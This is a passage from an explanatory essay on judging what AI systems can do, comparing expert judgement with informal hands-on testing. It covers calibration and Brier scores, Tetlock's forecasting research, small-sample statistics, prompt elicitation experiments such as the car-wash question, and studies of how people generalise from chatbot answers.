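# Expert judgement and informal hands-on testing as evidence of what AI can do

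## What is being compared and how calibration is measured

People judge what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do mainly in two ways. Some rely on experts, meaning people with professional knowledge of AI or of the field in which it is being tested, and on the test results those experts produce. Others try their own prompts on a system, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, and judge by the answers, with no fixed protocol or scoring rule. This is informal hands-on testing, and a large part of the public can now do it. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

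The two routes often lead to opposite beliefs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, described the resulting disagreement in an April 2026 post archived by Thread Reader. Many people, Karpathy wrote, had tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and concluded too much from it. They shared videos of its voice mode giving bad answers when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Other people paid for the strongest programming agents, used them at work, and watched them finish problems that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy thought the two groups were "speaking past each other", since both sets of observations were accurate.

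The software developer Simon Willison (2026) added that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product, which most of its users could not have guessed. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Someone who talked to ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 and came away unimpressed may have judged that system correctly, but was wrong to assume it was the state of the art.

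The enthusiasts Karpathy describes also judge AI from an unrepresentative sample of tasks. Karpathy says the recent gains were concentrated in technical work such as programming, where a computer can check the answer, and were much smaller in everyday writing and advice. A programmer's high opinion of a model is therefore a poor guide to how well it drafts a letter of condolence.

Attitude toward AI is also separate from accuracy, because a person can dislike AI and still judge its abilities well. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) sorted people into doubters, power users and "resisters", who believe AI is powerful but want no part of it.

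### Who judges, and on what evidence

Who is judging and what they base their judgement on are separate questions, and describing the comparison as experts versus amateurs conflates them.

AI researchers know how developers build these systems and where they tend to fail. Staff at AI companies also see models before release, and they profit if others are impressed. A specialist in the tested field, such as a radiologist or a tax lawyer, can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds plausible, which an AI researcher often can't. Members of the public know their own tasks better than any of these groups.

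Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2013. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project moved its top 2% of forecasters each year into elite teams. Some experts the project consulted expected these forecasters' accuracy to fall back towards the average, as it would if they had just been lucky, but it didn't.

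Any of these judges can use any kind of evidence, including personal trials, scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and trends in those scores. Willison's check on the voice mode was an informal test consisting of one question, and it was informative because Willison knew what the answer implied. Informal tests can also contribute to benchmarks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of easy questions, began with a collection of widely shared social-media posts of chatbots failing at simple things. If a researcher with benchmark tables predicts better than a casual user with three prompts, the result alone doesn't show whether the difference is due to the researcher or the tables.

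### Four questions under one name

"How good is AI?" can mean at least four things.

1. Can the best available system do this task at all?
2. How reliably does it do it?
3. Will it help me with my task?
4. What will systems be able to do in two years?

The first is about capability, what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. One genuine success shows that the system has the ability, but one failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, extra tools or another attempt might have brought the ability out (researchers call this elicitation).

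Measuring reliability requires repeated trials, and Kelly and colleagues show how far it can lag behind capability. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four close variants of one problem. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each could get at least one answer right in every family. But the chance of getting all sixteen right, with four tries at each of the four variants, averaged only 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the all-sixteen measure. The team kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. They do show that a tester may see a system fail at a task it can do.

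Whether a system helps a user depends on their work and, above all, on who checks the output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. This agent may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it runs unattended. The user's skill also matters. Axios cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. They may have improved with practice, or people who do well with the tool may be more likely to keep using it.

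Saying what AI will be able to do two years from now requires a forecast, because no test of present systems can settle it. An excellent judge of today's models can still be bad at forecasting the next ones.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Judges can be compared fairly only if they state probabilities, which can then be checked against what happens. A judge is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the things the judge calls 70% likely turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score reflects both. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The score is the average of (f − x)² over all events, where f is the stated probability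 and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a chatbot attempts ten tasks and succeeds at seven. Judge A had given every task a 70% chance of success. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.10, which gives a score of 0.21 when averaged over the ten tasks. Judge B had given a 95% chance to the seven tasks that succeeded and 40% to the three that failed. Each success adds 0.0025 and each failure adds 0.16, so the total is just under 0.50 and the score is about 0.05.

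Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but A's numbers don't help anyone decide which tasks to delegate. Judge B is somewhat miscalibrated, having said 40% about things that never happened, but anyone who followed B's numbers would have delegated the right seven tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher number. B ranks all 21 pairs here correctly, while A gives both members of every pair the same number.

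The Brier score splits exactly into these two kinds of error, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) set out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The calculation groups forecasts by their stated probability. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of success in its group. The other part, which they call refinement, is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of success in the group. Refinement is zero when every group contains only successes or only failures. The table applies this calculation to A and B and to two cruder judges, one who saw an impressive demonstration and one who saw an embarrassing failure.

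| Judge | Stated probabilities | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% for seven, 40% for three | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dazzled | 100% for all ten | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Disappointed | 10% for all ten | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Both of the crude judges would have done better to say 50% every time.

Ten tasks are far too few to establish calibration. If each of B's three doubtful tasks really had a 40% chance of success, all three would still fail about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so B may have been right about the odds. Scores on different sets of tasks are not comparable, so judges need to answer the same questions before anyone ranks them. On a set where the system succeeds 95% of the time, a judge with no insight who says 95% for every task also scores about 0.05.

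### How political experts scored

The best-known attempt to grade experts in this way comes from outside AI. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting numerical predictions from people who analysed political and economic events for a living. The project ran for almost twenty years and covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, participants rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10; a typical question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then compared the ratings with what happened and scored the experts on calibration and discrimination.

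The experts were overconfident. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. They struggled to predict events in their own fields better than experts from other fields did. For leadership changes, policy shifts and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue.

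Popular accounts usually go further. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that the specialists were barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps. In their paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues deny that the study showed experts to be no better than chimps. Tetlock is partly responsible for the confusion, because *Superforecasting* also calls the average expert roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. The passage, quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, adds that this average combined two groups. One did no better than random guessing, and did worse on longer-range questions, while the other beat chance by a modest margin. The study's set-up may also have lowered the scores, because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity and they had nothing to gain or lose publicly.

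The long-range paper scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists clearly beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, with average Brier scores of 0.034 against 0.057. On which national borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is thin evidence, because there were only four proliferation specialists in the first round and eleven in the second. Still, it suggests that whether specialist knowledge improves accuracy depends on the topic.

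### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose snap decisions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where they disagreed and were somewhat surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

They concluded that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. It can work only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before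 the blood tests came back. People who pick individual stocks don't meet the first, since any public cue would already be reflected in the price.

In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected them and made his hunches come true. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud, and may not notice where the boundary lies. Confidence doesn't help locate it, because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Their paper synthesizes earlier research and doesn't report a new experiment, but its core view is widely shared. Larrick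 and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

A daily chatbot user gets plenty of practice, but the quality of the feedback depends on the task. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, while a person who asks about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease may never learn that the answer was wrong. A fluent wrong answer that nobody checks will feel like one more success, which puts the user uncomfortably close to the typhoid doctor's position.

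The evidence on whether models behave regularly is also mixed. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on close variants of it. Among the twelve best models, most sets of variants with any failure had exactly one variant that caused failures. Difficulty for people was a poor guide too. Across 19 categories of question, models tended to do better on the categories people found harder (a rank correlation of −0.64), though people and models answered different sets of questions, all written to trip models up. The systems people use also keep changing. Of the 18 models in that November 2026 paper, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions in late July.

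Users can still learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good bets pay off on average, even though any one hand may lose. Similarly, a frequent user can learn that a given model gets a familiar sort of request right nineteen times in twenty, but predicting which request it will get wrong is much harder. Experience can therefore turn a user into judge A fairly quickly, at least for that user's own tasks and until the next model arrives. Becoming judge B is harder because it requires cues that may not exist.

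Slow feedback makes it hard for researchers to get good at forecasting AI several years ahead. Experiments on current models take hours or days, so a researcher can become very good at judging those models, but a two-year forecast takes two years to check. Making a hundred such forecasts at once helps less than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on how fast the models improve, so they will tend to be too high or too low together.

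How regular the environment is is debatable. Kahneman and Klein classed long-term political forecasting among environments with practically no valid cues, and read Tetlock's results as showing that the task was impossible. The later result on nuclear proliferation suggests that this was too sweeping. Trends in benchmark scores may give AI forecasters something better than a political analyst's hunches. Simple formulas tend to beat human judges when cues are weak, mainly because formulas are consistent. But Kahneman and Klein say this advantage depends on circumstances being unlikely to change so much that the formula goes out of date.

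Forecasting tournaments supply some of the missing feedback by asking the same people many questions with definite answers and scoring every answer. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do. Few AI researchers have trained this way, and their daily success with current systems gives them the kind of partial skill that can make people overconfident about future systems.

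## What a handful of prompts can and cannot show

Someone who gives a chatbot ten tasks and gets ten good answers has taken a small sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats the questions in formal tests of language models as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on the sample estimates the success rate across that population, and the estimate gets more precise as the number of questions grows.

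If a system fails on a share p of tasks, its chance of getting ten in a row right is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten successes in ten tries therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Three successes in three tries rule out only rates above 63%. With no failures, thirty tries lower the bound to just under 10%, a hundred lower it to 3%, and about 300 are needed to reach 1%.

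Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. For more than 30 cases, the upper bound on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For ten tries, the shortcut gives 30%, which is a little too high.

The usual formula for an error bar on a success rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for a handful of prompts. If a model answers all three of three prompts correctly, the formula gives an error of zero, which would mean the true success rate is certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates, and found that error bars of this kind were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95%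 intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One method they recommend instead is the Wilson interval, which runs from 40% to 89% after seven successes in ten.

A bound also differs from a best guess. A tester who starts with no idea of the success rate and then sees ten successes in ten tries should put the chance that the next try fails at about one in twelve. Few people start with no idea, though, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that outside information is especially valuable when no failure has yet occurred. Someone who knows that similar systems fail on one such task in twenty should still take that rate into account after seeing ten good answers.

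### Ten prompts are rarely ten independent draws

All of these bounds describe the best case. According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the shortcut holds only for independent events with a constant probability. Drawing conclusions about a wider population of tasks also requires a random sample of those tasks. Prompts that people think up themselves usually meet neither requirement.

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't make the result of another more or less likely. Ten questions about Roman history aren't independent, because a system that is weak on Roman history will tend to get many of them wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct error bar was three times as wide as one that treated the questions as independent. Error bars shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the related questions gave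 only about as much information as a ninth as many independent ones.

Repeating a single question is worse still. In one of Miller's worked examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. On that assumption, an estimate from one question asked twenty times has about seven times the variance of an estimate from twenty different questions each asked once. Answers in one long conversation are also linked, because earlier answers are part of the input for later ones.

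A person trying out a chatbot types what comes to mind, perhaps a riddle from social media or a question about their home town, rather than a random sample of the tasks they would use it for. These prompts may be harder or easier than those tasks, and adding more of the same sort doesn't correct the error. People also choose when to stop, so someone determined to find a failure can keep going until one appears. The number of tries it took is then more informative than the failure.

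### Why a success usually counts for more than a failure

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, experimented in June 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. In *GPT 3*, Branwen argued that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", in response to the many people posting the model's mistakes as proof of what it couldn't do. A single failed prompt couldn't settle whether the model was able to do a task, because a different prompt might work. Branwen compared sampling to an IQ test, which is easy to fail on purpose but hard to ace by accident.

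*Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, another early post on GPT-3, makes the same point with an experiment. It describes asking the model for the opening of an invented story and changing only the line that introduced it. Calling it an "award winning short story" produced better prose than more modest introductions did.

The car-wash question is a clearer case because it has a right answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there to be washed. With no other instructions, the model recommended driving in none of 20 tries. When the prompt described the user and their parked car, it did so in 6 of 20. When the prompt added no facts but required the model to set out the situation and the task before answering,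 it did so in 17 of 20. With all the additions together, it recommended driving in all 20.

Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put nearly the same question to 53 models with no surrounding instructions (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026). Thirty-three of them, including Sonnet 4.5, got it wrong ten times out of ten, and Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Jo's experiment shows that this was false for Sonnet 4.5, whose ten failures were evidence about only one prompt.

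Researchers now study elicitation as a subject in itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, where an underestimate could be harmful. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* equates the possible gains from elicitation with those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a benchmark of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A casual user who tries one plain prompt is at the light end of that range.

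### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule can be used to work out how far a test result should change a tester's belief that a system is capable. The tester multiplies their starting odds by the probability of the result if the system is capable, divided by its probability if the system is not. If a capable system succeeds at a certain task 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time, a failure is nine times as likely from the incapable system. A tester who began at even odds should, after one failure, give a 10% chance that the system is capable.

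Suppose that careless prompting, or a weaker version of the product, halves both success rates, to 45% and 5%. The capable system now fails 55% of the time and the incapable one 95%, so a failure is evidence against capability by only about 1.7 to 1. Starting from even odds, a failure leaves a 37% chance that the system is capable. A success is still evidence for capability by 9 to 1, because 45% is nine times 5%.

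Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a system is incapable than a single failure only if the tester changes something between tries. If each try has its own separate chance of a bad prompt, three failures lower the chance that the system is capable from 37% to 16%. Now suppose the tester uses the same set-up every time, and there is an even chance that it is broken in a way that blocks every success. The success rates on a single try are still 45% for a capable system and 5% for an incapable one, but after three failures the chance that the system is capable is 37%, the same as after one. After ten failures it rises to 43%, because even an incapable system would probably have succeeded at least once in ten tries with a working set-up, so an unbroken run of failures starts to suggest that the set-up is broken.

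| Result, starting from a 50% chance that the system is capable | Sound test | Separate chance of a bad prompt on each try | Possibly broken set-up, never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One failure | 10% | 37% | 37% |
| Three failures | 0.1% | 16% | 37% |
| Ten failures | near 0% | 0.4% | 43% |

Testing an outdated or modified model is a set-up fault of this lasting kind. Branwen reports that the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for GPT-3's mistakes through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Some of that improvement would probably have appeared on a second run of the game too, because the retest included only questions that had been failed once.

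Academic testers often have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The models in the median paper trailed the best one publicly available at the time of testing by more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends partly on estimated test dates, and the lag was about a third as large in the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a known score. Roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only about a fifth of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on.

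### Can anything show that an ability is absent?

Taken literally, Branwen's rule would let an enthusiast explain away every failure, since there is always another prompt to try. Some prompts also contain the reasoning the model missed. When the model failed the bare version of Jo's question, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then corrected itself 19 times out of 20, but the follow-up almost gives the answer away, and Jo acknowledges that it is leading.

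A prompt that fixes one failure can also cause others. GPT-3 had been giving confident, silly replies to nonsense questions, and one admired prompt told it to answer "Yo be real" instead. Davis tried a version of this prompt on other questions and published every result. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to questions that made sense, and "I don't know" to quite easy ones.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, make the boldest claim that such failures come from how models are prompted. They wrote 1,145 everyday requests that each hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The team then retried requests that four models had failed, either pointing out the trap or asking about it separately. Each method corrected more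 than 90% of the failures.

However, the team re-asked only the cases in which the model's first answer had mentioned the problem but still complied with the request. Depending on the model, 29% to 60% of answers never mentioned the problem, and in those cases the model may have lacked the knowledge. The experiment shows that models sometimes fail to apply knowledge they have, but it doesn't show that this explains most of the failures.

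Failures can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability if skilled people who wanted it to succeed tried many different approaches on the strongest version. Casual testers rarely check for as many other causes of failure as Branwen, who looked for a bad prompt, too little context, a quirk in how the model encodes text, and unlucky random sampling before considering that the model might lack the ability.

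### When a success is weak evidence

A success carries a weight of 9 to 1 only if an incapable system rarely succeeds. Wunderlich's test offered two options, "walk" and "drive", so a system that guessed would be right half the time, and a success would count only 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose correctly, but only five of those were right on all ten later tries. One of the 11, Perplexity's Sonar, was wrong on all ten. Its first answer was based on the argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive.

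The answer may also have been in the system's training data. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model missed a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. A tester who used the original puzzle would have recorded a success. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) dealt with this risk by adding a mathematics exam published in May 2024, seven months after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. People can guard against the same risk by testing with their own unpublished documents.

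The most common weakness is probably that the tester can't tell whether the answer is right. In the earlier example, the system succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time. If the tester accepts half of all wrong answers because they sound plausible, the capable system seems to succeed 95% of the time and the incapable one 55%. An apparent success then favours the capable system by only 1.7 to 1, which makes it as weak as the evidence from a failure under careless prompting. An answer the tester recognises as wrong still favours the incapable system by 9 to 1. So a radiologist who catches a mistake in a scan report learns much more about the system than a patient who finds the report convincing.

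The asymmetry also applies only to claims about what a system *can* do. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a system never makes a certain mistake, while even 300 successes are consistent with a 1% failure rate.

### What gets shared

Many opinions rest on other people's prompts, and the public sees only the results that someone chose to post. If a system fails on 1% of requests and a million people each make one, there are 10,000 failures available to post. A system that fails a hundred times less often still produces 100. A screenshot of a ridiculous answer is therefore almost no evidence of how often such answers occur.

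The car-wash question spread this way. According to Jo, it began as a post on the social network Mastodon reporting that four chatbots had all said to walk, and it later drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. Kelly and colleagues used the features of such posts as selection rules for their benchmark, requiring each question to be simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. A failure on a dull or specialised task is much less likely to spread, however much it matters to the person who needed the answer.

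Impressive demonstrations are filtered in the same way. Branwen read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for each one selected for an experiment, and estimated that GPT-3 took three to five for each one worth showing. That was a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the chosen poems couldn't have measured it. The story experiment presented the first five usable results for each prompt, but its author remarked that most of their other GPT-3 posts had not been so strict. A genuine success can still prove that something is possible, but readers need to know the number of attempts to learn anything about the success rate.

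### Testing the work that will be delegated

A personal test is strongest when the tester does the task repeatedly, can check the results, and intends to hand the task over to the AI. Suppose a bookkeeper wants a chatbot to sort receipts into expense categories and already has last year's receipts, correctly sorted. The bookkeeper picks 30 at random and gives each to the chatbot in a new conversation, using the same model and prompt as the real job will. If the chatbot sorts all 30 correctly, its failure rate on receipts like these is probably below 10%. If it sorts 27 correctly, the failure rate is somewhere between about 3% and 26%.

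This set-up avoids most of the earlier difficulties. The receipts are picked at random, the answers are known, and the model can't have memorised private paperwork. A clumsy prompt doesn't distort the result, because the same prompt will be used for the real sorting. Bowyer and colleagues observe that companies increasingly build small, specialised tests like this, because large public benchmarks often don't resemble the work. A good answer key can be expensive (labelling one set of 510 legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million), but the bookkeeper already has one.

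Testing a chatbot on 30 receipts gives a bookkeeper better evidence of how well it handles receipts than a public benchmark score or an AI researcher's general opinion of the model. The test is weak evidence of whether the chatbot can draft a tax appeal, and the bookkeeper will have to repeat it when the provider changes the model.

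## Experiments on how people judge a chatbot after using it

A tester can use probability theory to calculate how much one answer should change their opinion of an AI system. Since about 2023, computer scientists and economists have been measuring how much people's opinions actually change. In a typical experiment, volunteers from an online recruitment site see how a system did on one question and predict how it will do on another.

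In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule by which a person who sees a system's answer to one question forms a new belief about how it will do on another. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to solve school maths problems too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so anyone who forms an opinion of one from a few prompts relies on a rule like this.

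### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues measured the rule by asking each respondent how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks ranging from law and chemistry exams to logic puzzles.

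In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, respondents usually kept their first number after seeing an answer. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and asked about those more often. The share of changed beliefs in the full dataset therefore doesn't show how often an answer changes beliefs in ordinary use.

Which questions changed people's beliefs was partly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model's first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. Respondents' explanations suggest how they reasoned. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know".

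Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question tended to lower expectations for hard questions, while a right one did little to raise them.

This weighting is roughly the opposite of what makes sense for judging capability, where a success usually counts for more because a poor prompt can cause a failure. It was still reasonable for the respondents, because they were predicting whether a model would get the next question right, and a failure is good evidence about that. It becomes a problem if people use it to judge what a system could do with a better prompt.

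### How a better model can serve people worse

Benchmarks fix the questions in advance. In real use, people choose them, and their choice depends on what they think the model is good at. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x|f) is the probability that a person brings question x to model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If one model gets everything right that another does and more besides, it can't score lower on a fixed set of questions. It can score lower in use, because people may bring it different questions.

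Their example has two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may assume it can do all of mathematics and trust it with single-variable problems.

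If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model has the higher error rate in use, but it is worse for the user only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The argument matters most for uses such as medical advice, where one error can outweigh many successes.

The team then looked for this effect in eight models of the time, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. Of the eight, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after short interactions, and that more capable models can therefore do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

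The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Respondents didn't state beliefs about the eight models, so the team used BERT to estimate what they would have believed. At the 99-to-1 weighting, the scores ran only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca. With errors weighted so heavily, a model's score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions it got wrong. The scores therefore imply that people would have given any of the models a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. GPT-4's disadvantage was a percentage point or two, estimated from 500 question pairs, and the scoring gave it almost no credit for making fewer errors. On an alternative score, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight when errors counted 19 times as much as successes, and came last only when they counted 99 times as much.

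The individual failures are more convincing. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked how players swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. Respondents who saw the first answer raised their expectations for the second, as most people would.

A small side experiment suggests why the habit leads to wrong predictions. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and their predictions were more accurate when a person had. They reasoned the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from whoever was answering. A person who can do one of these problems can usually do the next, and this was less true of the language models. With only two tasks and 15 people supplying the human answers, the experiment can't show how general the difference is.

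### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a more specific account of what people do. They call it human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. In their model, a person thinks of an agent as having a single level of ability and of each task as having a level of difficulty. The difficulty a person expects an AI to face is

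λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for complete projection.

This way of thinking works well for human students. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 15%. A success on a hard problem is four times as likely to come from the strong student, while a success on an easy problem is only about 1.2 times as likely. A failure on an easy problem is four times as likely to come from the weak student, and a failure on a hard one about twice as likely. Teachers are therefore right to be impressed when a student solves a hard problem and worried when a student fails an easy one. But these distinctions are misleading for an AI if its chance of success is unrelated to how hard people find a problem.

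In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It did about as well on the problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

Their average prediction was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they were poor at predicting which school maths problems the system would get wrong. Learning how it did on another problem didn't help them much, because they also interpreted that result by how hard the problem was for humans. Their expectations rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

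The initial prediction is understandable, because someone who has never seen a breakdown of ChatGPT's mistakes has no reason to guess that a task's difficulty for humans is irrelevant, and for many systems it will be relevant. The prediction becomes a more serious problem if people still make it after seeing how the system performs.

Projection also affects how people react to mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that people have checked, so its usual mistake is to give a sound answer to a different question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to put the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

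The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Some participants saw mistakes a person might make, and others saw stranger mistakes that earlier raters had judged equally useless. The strange mistakes lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the ordinary ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange mistakes and 3.3% of the others used Dewey, but these were only about six and fifteen people.

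A human adviser who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem not to be listening. Dewey made this mistake because of a faulty text match, which is little evidence about the quality of the advice in its library. But the parents couldn't know how often such mismatches happened, so it was reasonable for them to lose some trust. The experiment shows that people react to how human a mistake looks as well as to how useless the answer is. A chatbot that makes a few bizarre errors can therefore lose users whom a less accurate chatbot with ordinary-looking errors would keep.

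### What feedback corrects

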